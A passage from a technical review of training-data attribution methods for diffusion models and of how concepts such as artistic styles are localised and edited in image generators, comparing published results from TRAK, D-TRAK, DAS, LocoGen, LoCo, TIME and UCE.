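Park and colleagues designed TRAK for classifiers, which output a label. In a diffusion model, different training pictures may matter at different steps, so Georgiev and colleagues adapted TRAK to attribute individual denoising steps. At each step they took the network's current estimate of the finished image and used the error in denoising that estimate as F. They could also restrict F to a patch of the image, to attribute only the object or the background. In their LDS tests on CIFAR-10 and on MS COCO, a set of captioned photographs, only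 their version of TRAK was predictive along the whole trajectory, but plain pixel similarity was competitive on CIFAR-10, especially in the early steps.

### A formula with less justification scores higher

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, wanted scores for the finished image. The natural choice for F is the training loss, the squared difference between the predicted noise ε_θ and the true noise ε. They got better results by computing the gradients from ‖ε_θ‖² instead, which leaves out the true noise. They call this method D-TRAK and say they have no satisfactory theoretical explanation for its success.

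On CIFAR-2, a set of 5,000 pictures from two CIFAR-10 classes, the change raised the LDS for generated images from 15.5 to 23.9 per cent with gradients averaged over 1,000 noise levels, and from 5.1 to 16.2 per cent with ten. Several other unjustified choices did about as well, including the plain average of the predicted noise, but using only the largest value in the prediction was worse than the training loss at ten and at 100 noise levels.

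They then blended the two formulas, using gradients of the form

2(η ε_θ − (1 − η) ε)ᵀ ∇_θ ε_θ

With η = 0.5 this formula is the training loss, up to a constant factor, and with η = 1 it is D-TRAK. The training loss did worst, and the LDS improved as η moved away from 0.5 in either direction. Plausibly, this is because a well-trained model predicts the noise closely, so at η = 0.5 the two terms nearly cancel and the small remainder is mostly random. Zheng and colleagues similarly suggest that the other formulas retain more of the information in ∇_θ ε_θ.

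TRAK's linear approximation more likely explains its lower score than a flaw in the LDS does. The LDS in these experiments uses the training loss as its output F, so it did not favour D-TRAK, which computes gradients of a different quantity. TRAK computed gradients of the training loss itself and still predicted it less well. Part of D-TRAK's advantage is that it needs less computation. On ArtBench-2, a set of 5,000 paintings in two styles, TRAK reached a comparable LDS when it used 1,000 noise levels and the best of the saved training checkpoints, but finding that checkpoint requires many more computations.

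Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, object to the loss itself. Two models can have equal losses while their noise predictions err in different directions. Their example is a model trained on cats and dogs that generates a cat. Retrained without the cats, it would draw a dog from the same seed, yet its loss might hardly change. They therefore compare the two models directly:

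τ_i ≈ E ‖ε_θ(x_t) − ε_θ without i(x_t)‖²

The Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) estimates this quantity from gradients, without retraining. The score squares the difference, so it can't distinguish training pictures that made the image more likely from those that made it less likely.

In a small check, Lin and colleagues removed 1,000 random training pictures, retrained the model, and regenerated 60 images. The change in pixels correlated at 0.257 with the change in loss and at 0.485 with the change in predicted noise. This counts against the LDS too, since a method can predict the loss well and still miss much of what happens to the picture. They still used the loss as the LDS output, for a fair comparison with D-TRAK. ArtBench-5 has 12,500 paintings in five styles. Their LDS results for generated images, using gradients from 100 noise levels, are given below in per cent.

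| Method | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-2 | ArtBench-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 4.0 | 1.7 | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| TRAK | 15.9 | 10.3 | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| D-TRAK | 25.7 | 16.1 | 26.5 | 23.9 |
| DAS | 30.7 | 23.7 | 32.3 | 32.8 |

Even the best of these scores is a rank correlation of about 0.3. DAS scored 43.1 (a correlation of about 0.43) on real CIFAR-2 pictures held back from training, but the lower figure is the relevant one for finding out whose work went into a generated image.

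### Deleting the highest-scored pictures

A more direct test is to remove the pictures that a method ranks highest, retrain the model and check how the image changes. Georgiev and colleagues did this for 50 generated images, deleting 200, 500 or 1,000 pictures each time. They used the retrained model only between steps 400 and 300, where the attribution was meant to apply, and used FID to measure how much the possible final images changed. For all three numbers of deleted pictures, deleting those chosen by TRAK had a larger effect than deleting those most similar to the generated image by CLIP or by pixels.

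For each of 60 generated images, Zheng and colleagues removed the 1,000 highest-scored training pictures, retrained the model on the rest, and generated again from the same seed. On CIFAR-2, the median pixel distance between the old and new images was 8.97 with D-TRAK's choices and 5.90 with TRAK's. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the figures were 15.07 and 11.02. CLIP similarity between the old and new images, where lower means a bigger change, also favoured D-TRAK, at 0.881 against 0.943 on CIFAR-2 and 0.769 against 0.840 on ArtBench-2. By these measures, which don't involve the training loss, D-TRAK found more influential pictures than TRAK. But each training set had only 5,000 pictures, so every deletion removed a fifth of the data, and the test can't show which of the deleted pictures were responsible for the change.

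Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with a method that never looks at the generator. Their Nonparametric Diffusion Attribution (NDA) cuts the generated image and all training pictures into small patches, adds noise to the generated ones, and compares them. A training patch u gets a weight proportional to

exp(−‖x_patch − √ᾱ_t · u‖² / (2(1 − ᾱ_t)))

Each patch of a training picture gets the weight it would have in an ideal denoiser that used only local regions. The picture's score is the sum of the weights of its best-matching patches, over all positions and several noise levels.

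After the deletions on CIFAR-2, the median pixel distance between the old and new images was 8.43 for NDA, 7.68 for D-TRAK and 6.68 for CLIP similarity. The order was the same on CelebA. But when the change was measured by the CLIP similarity between the old and new images, D-TRAK's deletions had a slightly larger effect than NDA's, so which method does best depends on the measure. NDA may well have an advantage on pixel distance because it also compares pixels.

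NDA's LDS for generated images was 15.9 per cent on CIFAR-2 and 7.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, far above the scores for whole-image CLIP similarity. Zhao and colleagues describe this as close to gradient-based methods and list D-TRAK at 18.8 and 11.1 per cent, but those are its results with ten noise levels. With 100, D-TRAK reached 25.7 and 16.1 per cent. Zhao and colleagues chose NDA's patch sizes by their LDS on held-out pictures, so although the method needs no access to a model, tuning it required retraining many models.

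NDA gives the same attributions for every model trained on the same data, and they are often useful. Some of what gradient methods recover may therefore depend on the pictures rather than on the particular network. If so, attributions could carry over between models with the same training set better than edits do.

### Newer tests on diffusion transformers

Liu and colleagues extended the removal test to diffusion transformers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, ArtBench-10 (ten styles) and MS COCO. For each dataset, they generated a set of images, collected the top-ranked 2 per cent of training pictures for each image, and deleted them all at once. They then retrained the model and compared the changes in the generated images with the changes after deleting an equal number of random pictures. They report the comparison as an AUC, where 0.5 means no better than random deletion and 1 means perfect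 separation. The figures below are averages over four measures of image similarity.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

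MUCS makes the model unlearn the generated image and checks which training pictures it then handles differently. TID, the new method, compares models' predictions much as DAS does, but it uses the same noise for the generated image and the training pictures and estimates the inverse matrix layer by layer, without random projection. TIDE is a small network trained to predict TID's rankings from the generator's activations. It attributes an image in milliseconds, which is less time than the generator takes to make one, but it works only for the model and dataset it was trained on.

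On MS COCO, the most varied of the three sets, the older gradient methods, DAS and D-TRAK, lose nearly all their advantage over similarity search. Their scores are level with DINO similarity, given standard errors of 0.024 to 0.028. Liu and colleagues had to adapt both methods to a different type of diffusion model, which may have lowered their scores. TID is ahead, though by less than on the paintings.

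Ablations of TID on CIFAR-10 also bear on D-TRAK's puzzle. TID's AUC fell from 0.835 to 0.757 when it used gradients of the denoising loss, but only to 0.814 when it used gradients of D-TRAK's squared output. The loss was again the worse choice, in a different architecture and in a test that doesn't use the loss to judge success, so the original finding was not an artefact of the LDS. Adding two correction terms from the exact derivation, which TID omits, changed the AUC by less than half a per cent in either direction. Using separate random noise for each picture reduced the AUC by 9.2 per cent.

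### Which pictures taught it "watercolour"?

An artist may want to know where an image's style came from, separately from its subject. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, argue that the LDS is badly suited to questions about one concept. If a training set has 2,000 watercolours, a random half of the set has about 1,000. That may be enough to learn the style, in which case models trained on different halves would all produce watercolours equally well. The output would change only if the number of watercolours fell below some threshold, and random halves never go that low. A sum of scores for individual pictures describes this threshold effect poorly, and the LDS can make the watercolours look unimportant. Zhang and colleagues accept the LDS for questions about a single number that describes the whole image.

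The CADT paper instead uses retrieval precision, the share of the top-ranked pictures that contain the concept. CADT runs the network twice on the same noisy image, once with the concept in the condition and once without it, and tracks the difference in activations through the denoising steps. It then looks for training pictures for which this difference follows a similar course.

In one experiment, a model was trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had to generate red triangles, which it had never seen. Ideally, one ranking of the training images would find the triangles and another the red shapes. D-TRAK, which gives a single ranking for the whole image, found the right colour nearly every time, but only 1 per cent of its top ten had the right shape. CADT ranks the training images separately for shape and colour; 92 per cent of its top ten for shape were triangles,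 and 94 per cent of its top ten for colour were red. A single ranking can therefore miss one of an image's sources almost completely.

However, precision is a seriously flawed replacement, because an ordinary classifier could score 100 per cent by finding every watercolour in the training set, without any information about the generator. Zhang and colleagues also retrained models on ArtBench-2 without the pictures that CADT ranked highest, and report that this changed the models more, and more consistently, than deleting pictures at random. They did not include rival methods in that comparison, and they acknowledge that their score does not measure what retraining would do.

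### Large models and payments to artists

The models in most of these tests are tiny by current standards. The CIFAR generators have 35.7 million weights and produce images 32 pixels wide. The ArtBench-2 and ArtBench-5 experiments use Stable Diffusion, but only after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Attribution in these experiments covers only the few thousand paintings used for fine-tuning, not the much larger collection used to train the model originally.

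The results reflect that limitation. Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on 30 generated images of cats and dogs, each painted in one of five styles. Of the five training pictures CADT ranked highest for each image, 91 per cent had the right style but only 19 per cent had the right animal. D-TRAK, TRAK and DAS found almost no animals. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because Stable Diffusion could already generate cats and dogs from its original training, so the fine-tuning pictures contributed little to the animals.

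Attribution may also be less accurate with larger training sets. D-TRAK and DAS both had a lower LDS on CIFAR-10, with 50,000 pictures, than on CIFAR-2, although DAS did not decline between the two ArtBench sets. Larger sets also require more computation, because gradient methods need gradients for every training picture at several noise levels. Liu and colleagues say this can approach the computation needed to train the model. The obvious check, retraining a large text-to-image model on dozens of random halves of its data, would take far more. Given the small-scale results, it is reasonable to expect that gradients contain some information about influence in large models too, but we can't estimate how much from those results.

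Zheng and colleagues give fair pay and credit for artists as a reason to develop attribution. The evidence so far supports using attribution scores to find pictures worth investigating, but not to divide payment among artists. Liu and colleagues warn that scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation. Paying artists according to how the generated image would change without their picture could be unfair, even if that change were estimated perfectly. If a training set contains two copies of a painting, leaving out either one may change nothing, so neither would earn anything, even if the generated image depends on the model having seen that painting.

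## Is a concept stored in the same place in every model?

An artist may ask the owner of an image generator to remove her style. The owner then has to choose which of several billion weights to change. If all generators stored styles in the same few layers, someone could find those layers once and every owner could edit the same layers in their own model. Localisation is the search for the layers, denoising steps or image positions that control a concept.

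"Stored" is a loose term, because researchers can't observe a concept directly in a layer and instead infer its location from one of two tests. They either put a layer's normal output back into a damaged run and see whether the concept returns, or withhold the concept from a layer in a normal run and see whether it disappears. The two tests can give different answers for the same model.

### Corrupting the prompt and restoring one layer

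Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted the restoring test, known as causal tracing, from research on language models. For Stable Diffusion and the caption "a house in the style of Van Gogh", it works as follows:

1. Generate the image normally and record the output of every layer.
2. Generate it again, but add random noise to the word embedding of "Van Gogh", which is the vector the text encoder starts from. The picture loses the style.
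3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the output of one layer with the output recorded in the normal run. For a layer of the U-Net, do this at every denoising step.
4. Check whether the style has come back, then move on to the next layer.

The importance of a layer is its average indirect effect,

AIE = |CLIP(x_restored, c) − CLIP(x_corrupted, c)|

where c is the original caption and CLIP is the CLIP score. To decide how high a score should count as a return of the concept, Basu and colleagues asked people to judge restored images for ten prompts per kind of concept. They then traced objects, styles, colours and actions with much larger sets of captions, such as 560 that combined 80 objects with seven styles. They paid little attention to viewpoints and numbers of objects, because the generator often gets those wrong anyway.

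The text encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. For all four kinds of concept, only the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject ("Gogh"), could restore the concept. Earlier tracing in language models had pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, so the same method worked in image generators but led to a different location.

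In the U-Net, many of the 70 layers could restore a concept, and which layers did so depended on the kind of concept. The first self-attention layer restored styles but not objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layer in the middle of the network restored only actions. Basu and colleagues concluded that cross-attention mattered little and that much of the knowledge was in self-attention and residual blocks.

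That conclusion depends on what a restored layer's output contains, which may include parts of the picture that the normal run had already formed. Basu and colleagues added noise to the whole prompt embedding instead of a single name, which left hardly any usable prompt. Restoring certain layers still brought the picture close to the original, possibly because the copied activations already included visual details such as brushstrokes. A layer that passes this test carries the concept at some point, but the model may have produced the concept elsewhere.

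Basu and colleagues used the single decisive layer in the text encoder to make a quick edit, which they call DiffQuickFix. It rewrites one matrix in that layer so that the encoder treats one phrase as another, which takes less than a second and needs no training images. For example, they updated the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, who held the office at the time. The CLIP score for the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Because the edit is confined to the text encoder, it changes what the U-Net receives when a user types the phrase but not the U-Net's ability to paint a face or a style.

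### No decisive layer in SDXL or DeepFloyd

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, repeated the tracing on other models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 again had one decisive layer in its text encoder. There was no such layer in SDXL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or in DeepFloyd, whose encoder is a language model called T5. In the U-Nets, about 5 per cent of SDXL's layers could restore a concept, while DeepFloyd had no layer with a strong effect.

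Basu and colleagues suggest that a single decisive layer appears only when a generator uses one CLIP encoder by itself. This fits all the models they traced, but they traced only a handful, and those models differ in many other ways.

A negative result from causal tracing is also hard to interpret. The test restores one layer at a time, so it can only find a layer that is sufficient by itself. If a model needs two layers together to produce Van Gogh's style, restoring either one alone may do nothing, and the style would seem to be stored nowhere.

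### Giving a few layers a different prompt

LocoGen (Basu et al., 2024) withholds the concept from several adjacent layers at once instead of restoring it. Normally, every cross-attention layer receives the same prompt embedding. LocoGen gives a window of m adjacent layers the embedding of "a painting", while all other layers still receive that of "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the picture shows a house without the style, the window controls the style.

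The search slides this window through the network and averages the CLIP score over a set of prompts at each position. For styles and objects, it picks the window that most reduces the image's match with the original prompt. For facts, such as who the British monarch is, it picks the window that gives the best match with the new answer. Basu and colleagues look for the smallest m that is enough.

LocoGen searches only adjacent layers because there are too many other combinations to test. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, which gives 66 windows of five adjacent layers but about 12 million ways of choosing any five. If two distant layers controlled a concept together, LocoGen could miss them.

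The table shows where the best window begins. The windows are two layers wide in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, and three to five layers wide in SDXL.

| Model | Objects | Style | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 15 | 45 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | depends on the prompt | 12 (Van Gogh), 16 (Monet) | 12 (US president), 6 (British monarch) |

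The paper counts the layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in two ways, so anyone reusing these numbers needs to know which count they come from. Its list of layers numbers 32 separate key and value matrices, but its test of window sizes counts 16 layers. Number 8 is therefore in the shrinking half of the U-Net in the list, but in the expanding half in the test.

Basu and colleagues asked five people to compare 132 pairs of images, one generated normally and one with the different prompt in the chosen window. The comparison did not include DeepFloyd. The raters saw some change in the concept in 92.6 per cent of cases, but this counts every rating above the lowest on a five-point scale. They gave a four or five, meaning a large change, in 87 per cent of cases for facts, 62 per cent for objects and only 37.5 per cent for styles. Changing the prompt in the window for a style therefore often weakens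 the style without removing it.

LocoGen's results also seem to conflict with the 2023 tracing results, in which cross-attention appeared unimportant in early Stable Diffusion, but both can be right. Restoring one cross-attention layer may have little effect while the others still receive a corrupted prompt, yet withholding the style from the two layers that contribute most of it may be enough to weaken the style in the image.

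The companion editing method, LocoEdit, rewrites the key and value matrices in the chosen window of the U-Net. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it removed styles about as well as DiffQuickFix, which edits the text encoder. Van Gogh's style could therefore reasonably be located in at least two parts of this model, the text encoder and the U-Net.

LocoEdit failed on DeepFloyd even though LocoGen had found a window of layers for each prompt, and the edited model produced meaningless images. Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the text encoder. In CLIP, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the last token of "Van Gogh" carries most of the style, and LocoEdit changes how the layers respond to that token alone. In DeepFloyd's T5 encoder, tokens also receive information from later ones, so other words in the prompt carry some of the style too. LocoGen isn't affected because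 it replaces the whole prompt embedding.

### Diffusion transformers

LocoGen has to generate images for every window, which takes a long time in a large model. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, rank the blocks of a transformer by how much the concept's words contribute to the image while the model generates it normally. The contribution of token j to image position i is

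c_ij = ‖ Σ_h a_ij^h · v_j^h · W_o^h ‖

where a_ij^h is the attention weight in head h, v_j^h is the token's value vector, and W_o^h is the matrix that converts the head's output for the next stage. The heat maps of Tang and colleagues add up only the attention weights. Here, a token with a large weight but a very small value vector gets a low score. Zarei and colleagues average the contributions over image positions, seeds and prompts, and select the K blocks with the highest totals.

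They check the selection by giving those blocks a neutral prompt, much as LocoGen does. In PixArt-α and SANA, which have separate cross-attention, they replace the cross-attention input with the neutral prompt. FLUX updates the prompt's vectors from block to block, so they run the model once with each prompt and copy the neutral prompt's vectors into the selected blocks. They test 1,279 concepts in six categories, using different prompts to select the blocks and to check them, so the selection has to work on new wordings.

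The three transformers differed considerably. SANA's most important blocks formed a narrow group, while PixArt-α's were more spread out. In FLUX, withholding the prompt from only two of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, but animals depended on many more blocks.

The number of blocks needed also varied widely within a category. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks, four were enough to suppress the styles of about 80 per cent of the artists. Picasso's style typically needed six to eight, and Van Gogh's about 12. Zarei and colleagues gave GPT-4o the artists grouped by the number of blocks needed, and its output suggested that abstract, simple styles needed fewer than detailed, textured ones. They support this with example images but no independent ratings of the styles, so it is only a hypothesis.

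### Visual autoregressive models

Visual autoregressive models that work from coarse to fine have scales instead of denoising steps, and they predict each scale from the prompt and all the coarser scales:

p(r | y) = ∏_s p(r_s | r_1, …, r_{s−1}, y)

Here y is the prompt and r_s is the set of image tokens at scale s, which the model predicts all at once.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, adapted the contribution score to this design. Their method, LoCo, calculates the score for each combination of layer, scale and image position, averages it over prompts and keeps the top 5 per cent. They also built LoCoBench, a set of 66,030 prompts for 1,467 concepts in ten categories. Each prompt has a neutral counterpart. For example, one about Batman is paired with "a person walking in a snowy forest".

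Jiang and colleagues tested two ways of using the selected combinations in Infinity-8B. The first swaps in the neutral prompt at those combinations during generation and needs no training. The second fine-tunes the model but restricts the changes to those combinations. They tested both with 4,703 risky prompts and an automatic nudity detector, and measured FID and the CLIP score on ordinary captions to check for damage.

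| Version of Infinity-8B | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 211 | 29.3 | 31.4 |
| Prompt swap, no training | 55 | 52.4 | 28.0 |
| Fine-tuning, top 5% | 75 | 29.9 | 31.1 |
| Fine-tuning, selected by layer and scale | 87 | 31.9 | 30.0 |
| Fine-tuning, selected by layer only | 96 | 33.2 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuning, selected by scale only | 159 | 48.2 | 26.9 |

Jiang and colleagues write that the prompt swap leaves the rest of the scene intact, but its FID of 52.4 is hard to reconcile with that claim. Fine-tuning the same locations removes somewhat less nudity but does almost no measurable harm to ordinary images, so it is the better edit.

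Jiang and colleagues also report that detections in HunyuanImage-3.0 fell from 652 to 80 with the prompt swap and to 112 with fine-tuning. They describe it as another next-scale model, but this needs confirming against the developers' own account before the result can count as a second success in the same family. If HunyuanImage-3.0 builds images another way, it has no scales of the kind LoCo requires, and it would be unclear what the method had located.

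### When a concept becomes fixed

The searches for layers in diffusion models provide little evidence about which denoising steps matter, because causal tracing restores a U-Net layer, and LocoGen supplies the neutral prompt, at every step.

A prompt-conditioned intervention over time changes the prompt during generation. For example, the model denoises with "a house" until step t and with "a house in the style of Van Gogh" from then on. Repeating this with many seeds gives the share of pictures that still acquire the style. If that share drops sharply when the switch comes after a certain step, the picture's style was largely fixed by then. Reversing the two prompts tests whether a style that has begun to appear survives after it is removed from the prompt. The turning points in the two tests may differ, because a half-finished picture may keep a style without further prompting but still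 be able to take on a different one.

Other kinds of evidence suggest that objects are determined fairly early in generation. In the small model that Georgiev and colleagues studied, the image was set to become a horse by about halfway through denoising. In the visual autoregressive models, Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7 per cent of the concept signal they target is in the first two scales, long before any fine detail exists. But timing alone is a poor guide to where to intervene. Selecting by scale regardless of layer gave the worst results in the table above, with 159 detections left and an FID of 48.2.

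Timings are also hard to transfer between models. Step 10 of 50 has no exact counterpart in a distilled model that takes four steps, and neither model's steps have exact counterparts in a model with ten scales. One could compare diffusion models by noise level instead of step number, but a distilled model may skip past the relevant level in a single step.

### Transferring the search or the location

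The search procedures have transferred fairly well. Basu and colleagues found a window with LocoGen in all five models they tried, and the contribution score worked on three diffusion transformers and, in an extended form, on Infinity. But each new architecture required changes. FLUX needed two parallel runs, and on Infinity the search had to cover scales and positions as well as layers. Three of the four studies also come from overlapping teams at the University of Maryland, so the results have little independent confirmation.

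Locations have transferred between models in only one case. OpenJourney has the same architecture as Stable Diffusion 1.5 but was fine-tuned on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, and its windows begin at the same layers. Basu and colleagues take this to mean that location depends more on architecture than on training data. But a fine-tuned model also inherits most of its weights, which could explain the match instead. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a similar U-Net that did not inherit those weights, and different layers control its objects and facts. That counts somewhat against the architectural explanation, although its text encoder is also different. A clearer test would be to train the same architecture twice from different random weights and run LocoGen on both.

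When editing a fine-tuned version of a known model, it therefore makes sense to start looking where the concept was found in the original. That location is little help with a new model, even one with the same developer and name. The four studies don't cover Qwen-Image-2.1 or FLUX 3 Image Klein, so anyone who wants to edit those models would have to search from scratch.

Within a single model, a concept's location can be quite stable. Jiang and colleagues compared LoCo's top 5 per cent for four concepts, including Batman and the Eiffel Tower. For the same concept, the selections overlapped with an average IoU of 89.6 per cent across 100 seeds and 83.7 per cent across 20 prompts. Selections for different concepts overlapped by only 4.4 per cent, not far above the 2.6 per cent expected from two random selections of that size.

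The overlap across seeds is surprisingly high for a method that selects image positions, since Batman can appear in a different place each time. Perhaps most prompts put him near the middle. If so, a fixed set of positions might work less well for a small Batman at the edge of a crowded street. Locations can be unstable in other models. In DeepFloyd, the window that controls the US president begins at a different layer from the one that controls the British monarch.

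### Does editing the located part beat editing another part?

An edit that succeeds in the layers a search selected doesn't show that the search was necessary, because the same edit might have worked elsewhere in the model. The control is to apply the same edit to an equally large part of the model that the search did not select.

Basu and colleagues ran this control for DiffQuickFix in 2023 by applying the same edit to the text encoder's other self-attention layers. Averaged over objects, styles and facts, the images' match to the old concept fell only when they edited the first layer. This is good evidence that causal tracing had found the right layer for this kind of edit. However, the result applies to a text encoder with one decisive layer, and SDXL and DeepFloyd don't have such an encoder.

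The evidence for LocoEdit is much weaker. Basu and colleagues compared editing the located layers with editing all cross-attention layers, and they show example images in which the wider edit gets some objects and facts wrong. They give no success rates for this comparison, and they did not try the edit on a different window of the same width. LocoGen does compare every window, but by swapping prompts. The DeepFloyd result shows that a window can respond to a prompt swap and still be unsuitable for editing.

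They also narrowed the search from layers to individual units. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, they ranked the 1,280 units in the layers they had located by how differently each responded to prompts with and without an artist's name. Switching off the top 50 or 100 weakened the style but also reduced image quality somewhat. They did not compare this with switching off 100 random units, so it is unclear how specific the units are. It is also unclear whether the units would work on new prompts, because the prompts used to choose them included those used to test them.

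Zarei and colleagues compared their ranking with an exhaustive search in PixArt-α. They withheld the style from every group of six adjacent blocks in turn and used CSD, a style-similarity score, to measure how much of it remained. The best group lowered the score from 0.848 to 0.767, and the six blocks with the highest contributions lowered it to 0.778. The ranking comes close to the best group with roughly a twenty-eighth of the computation. But they don't report the average group's score, so it's unclear how much better the ranking is than an arbitrary choice.

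They then fine-tuned only the selected blocks of PixArt-α and compared this with fine-tuning all 28. Training five blocks removed artists' styles about as well, did less harm to related styles and general image quality, and used about 30 per cent less memory. Training nine blocks to teach the model a new subject, such as a particular dog, gave better results than training all 28. In both comparisons, the number of blocks differed as well as the choice of blocks. They did not test randomly selected blocks, so some of the benefit might come from training fewer blocks, whichever they are.

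Jiang and colleagues compared LoCo's top 5 per cent on Infinity with a random 5 per cent and with the lowest-scoring 5 per cent, using 500 prompts from LoCoBench. They reported CLIP scores for the concept they wanted to remove and for the rest of the scene.

| Combinations changed | Target concept | Background |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
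| Top 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

The top 5 per cent removed far more of the concept than the random selection and did almost no harm to the background. Each selection changed the same number of combinations, so the choice of location must explain the difference. The table probably refers to fine-tuning, because Jiang and colleagues give the same score of 0.185 for their fine-tuned version elsewhere. They also searched every pair of layer and scale, and the best region reached 0.182, barely lower than LoCo.

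The advantage over fine-tuning the whole model is smaller and less certain. Full fine-tuning left 82 nudity detections with an FID of 30.1, compared with 75 and 29.9 for the top 5 per cent, although full fine-tuning took 35 minutes instead of six. Its scores are identical to those reported for S-VARE, an earlier erasure method, so S-VARE was presumably the baseline. Jiang and colleagues also train their own version to preserve ten unrelated concepts. If S-VARE was trained with a different objective, part of the small gap may come from that difference rather than from the location of the edit.

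The gap was much larger when they tested whether poisoned training images could plant a brand's logo in the model. With the logo in 10 per cent of the training images, it appeared in 51.5 per cent of test images when they trained only the located combinations, and in 4.2 per cent when they trained the whole model. But that experiment didn't include a random selection of the same size for comparison, so it can't show how much of the effect came from choosing the right combinations and how much from training fewer of them.

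## Does an edit hold for new prompts and after further training?

After choosing which matrices to change, an editor has to find new values for them. The fastest methods compute those values by solving an equation, which takes seconds or minutes and needs no training pictures. The equation also gives a rough prediction of how the edit will affect images from prompts the editor never considered.

### Turning roses blue

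Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, wanted to change what a generator assumes when the prompt leaves a detail open, such as the colour of roses. Their method, TIME, starts from a source prompt, "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt, "a pack of blue roses":

1. The text encoder turns both prompts into vectors.
2. TIME pairs the vectors of the words that occur in both prompts and drops the vector for "blue". The destination vector for "roses" still contains some information about "blue", because that word comes before it.
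3. In each cross-attention layer, TIME computes the keys and values that the destination vectors produce.
4. It then replaces the layer's key and value matrices with new ones that give the source vectors almost the same keys and values.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and their key and value matrices make up 2.2 per cent of the diffusion model's weights. The edit takes about 0.4 seconds and does not change the text encoder.

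For a value matrix W, the new matrix W′ minimises

Σ ‖W′c_i − v_i‖² + k‖W′ − W‖²

where the c_i are the source vectors and the v_i are the values of the matching destination vectors. The first term pulls the output for "roses" towards the output for blue roses. The second keeps the new matrix close to the old one, and k sets how much this matters. TIME solves the same problem for the key matrix.

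With a single vector c, one can solve this by hand. Let c be the vector for "lime" and v the value for "lemon", and write D for the change W′ − W. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

(Dc + Wc − v)cᵀ + kD = 0

and the solution is

D = (v − Wc)cᵀ / (k + |c|²)

The edited matrix therefore turns any other prompt vector x into

W′x = Wx + (v − Wc) · (c·x) / (k + |c|²)

Every prompt shifts in the direction from lime to lemon, by an amount that depends on the prompt's inner product with c. The numbers below are invented, with all vectors of length 1 and k = 0.1.

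| Prompt | Inner product with "lime" | Shift, as a share of the distance from lime to lemon |
|---|---|---|
| "a lime" | 1.0 | 91% |
| "a wedge of lime" | 0.8 | 73% |
| "a kiwi fruit" | 0.6 | 55% |
| "a bicycle" | 0 | 0% |

The edit should change the wedge of lime but not the kiwi, yet it shifts both for the same reason. The kiwi would pick up about half of what distinguishes a lemon from a lime, perhaps including the yellow skin, though it would not turn into a lemon. Raising k to 1 reduces the shifts to 50, 40 and 30 per cent, which weakens the edit but still shifts both the wedge and the kiwi.

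Orgad and colleagues found this kind of spillover when they edited the gender that the model assumes for a profession. Editing the model to show more software developers as women also made it show more chief executives as women. Professions with the same stereotypical gender tended to affect one another most, which fits the formula if those professions have similar vectors. The researchers did not test this directly by comparing the size of the side effects with the inner products.

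When k was varied on eight validation edits, generality stayed between 62 and 68 per cent as k rose from 0.01 to 100, then fell to 33 per cent at 100,000. According to the formula, k matters only once it is comparable to |c|², so real prompt vectors are presumably far longer than the ones in the example. At k = 10,000, specificity was still only 66.5 per cent, while generality had already dropped to 49 per cent. Weakening these edits by raising k reduced generality more than it improved specificity.

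### Protecting a list of concepts

If the kiwi must not change, the editor can add that demand to the equation. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do this with a method called UCE. It changes the same key and value matrices as TIME, but minimises

Σ over edited c: ‖W′c − v‖² + Σ over protected p: ‖W′p − Wp‖²

The new matrix should send each edited concept to its target and each protected concept to wherever the old matrix sent it. Setting the derivative to zero again gives the solution directly:

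W′ = (Σ v cᵀ + Σ W p pᵀ) (Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

TIME is the special case in which the protected vectors are the coordinate axes of the embedding space, scaled according to k, so every direction is protected equally. UCE keeps the axes among its protected vectors because otherwise the last matrix may have no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026), a later paper on erasure, points out that including them also helps preserve other concepts.

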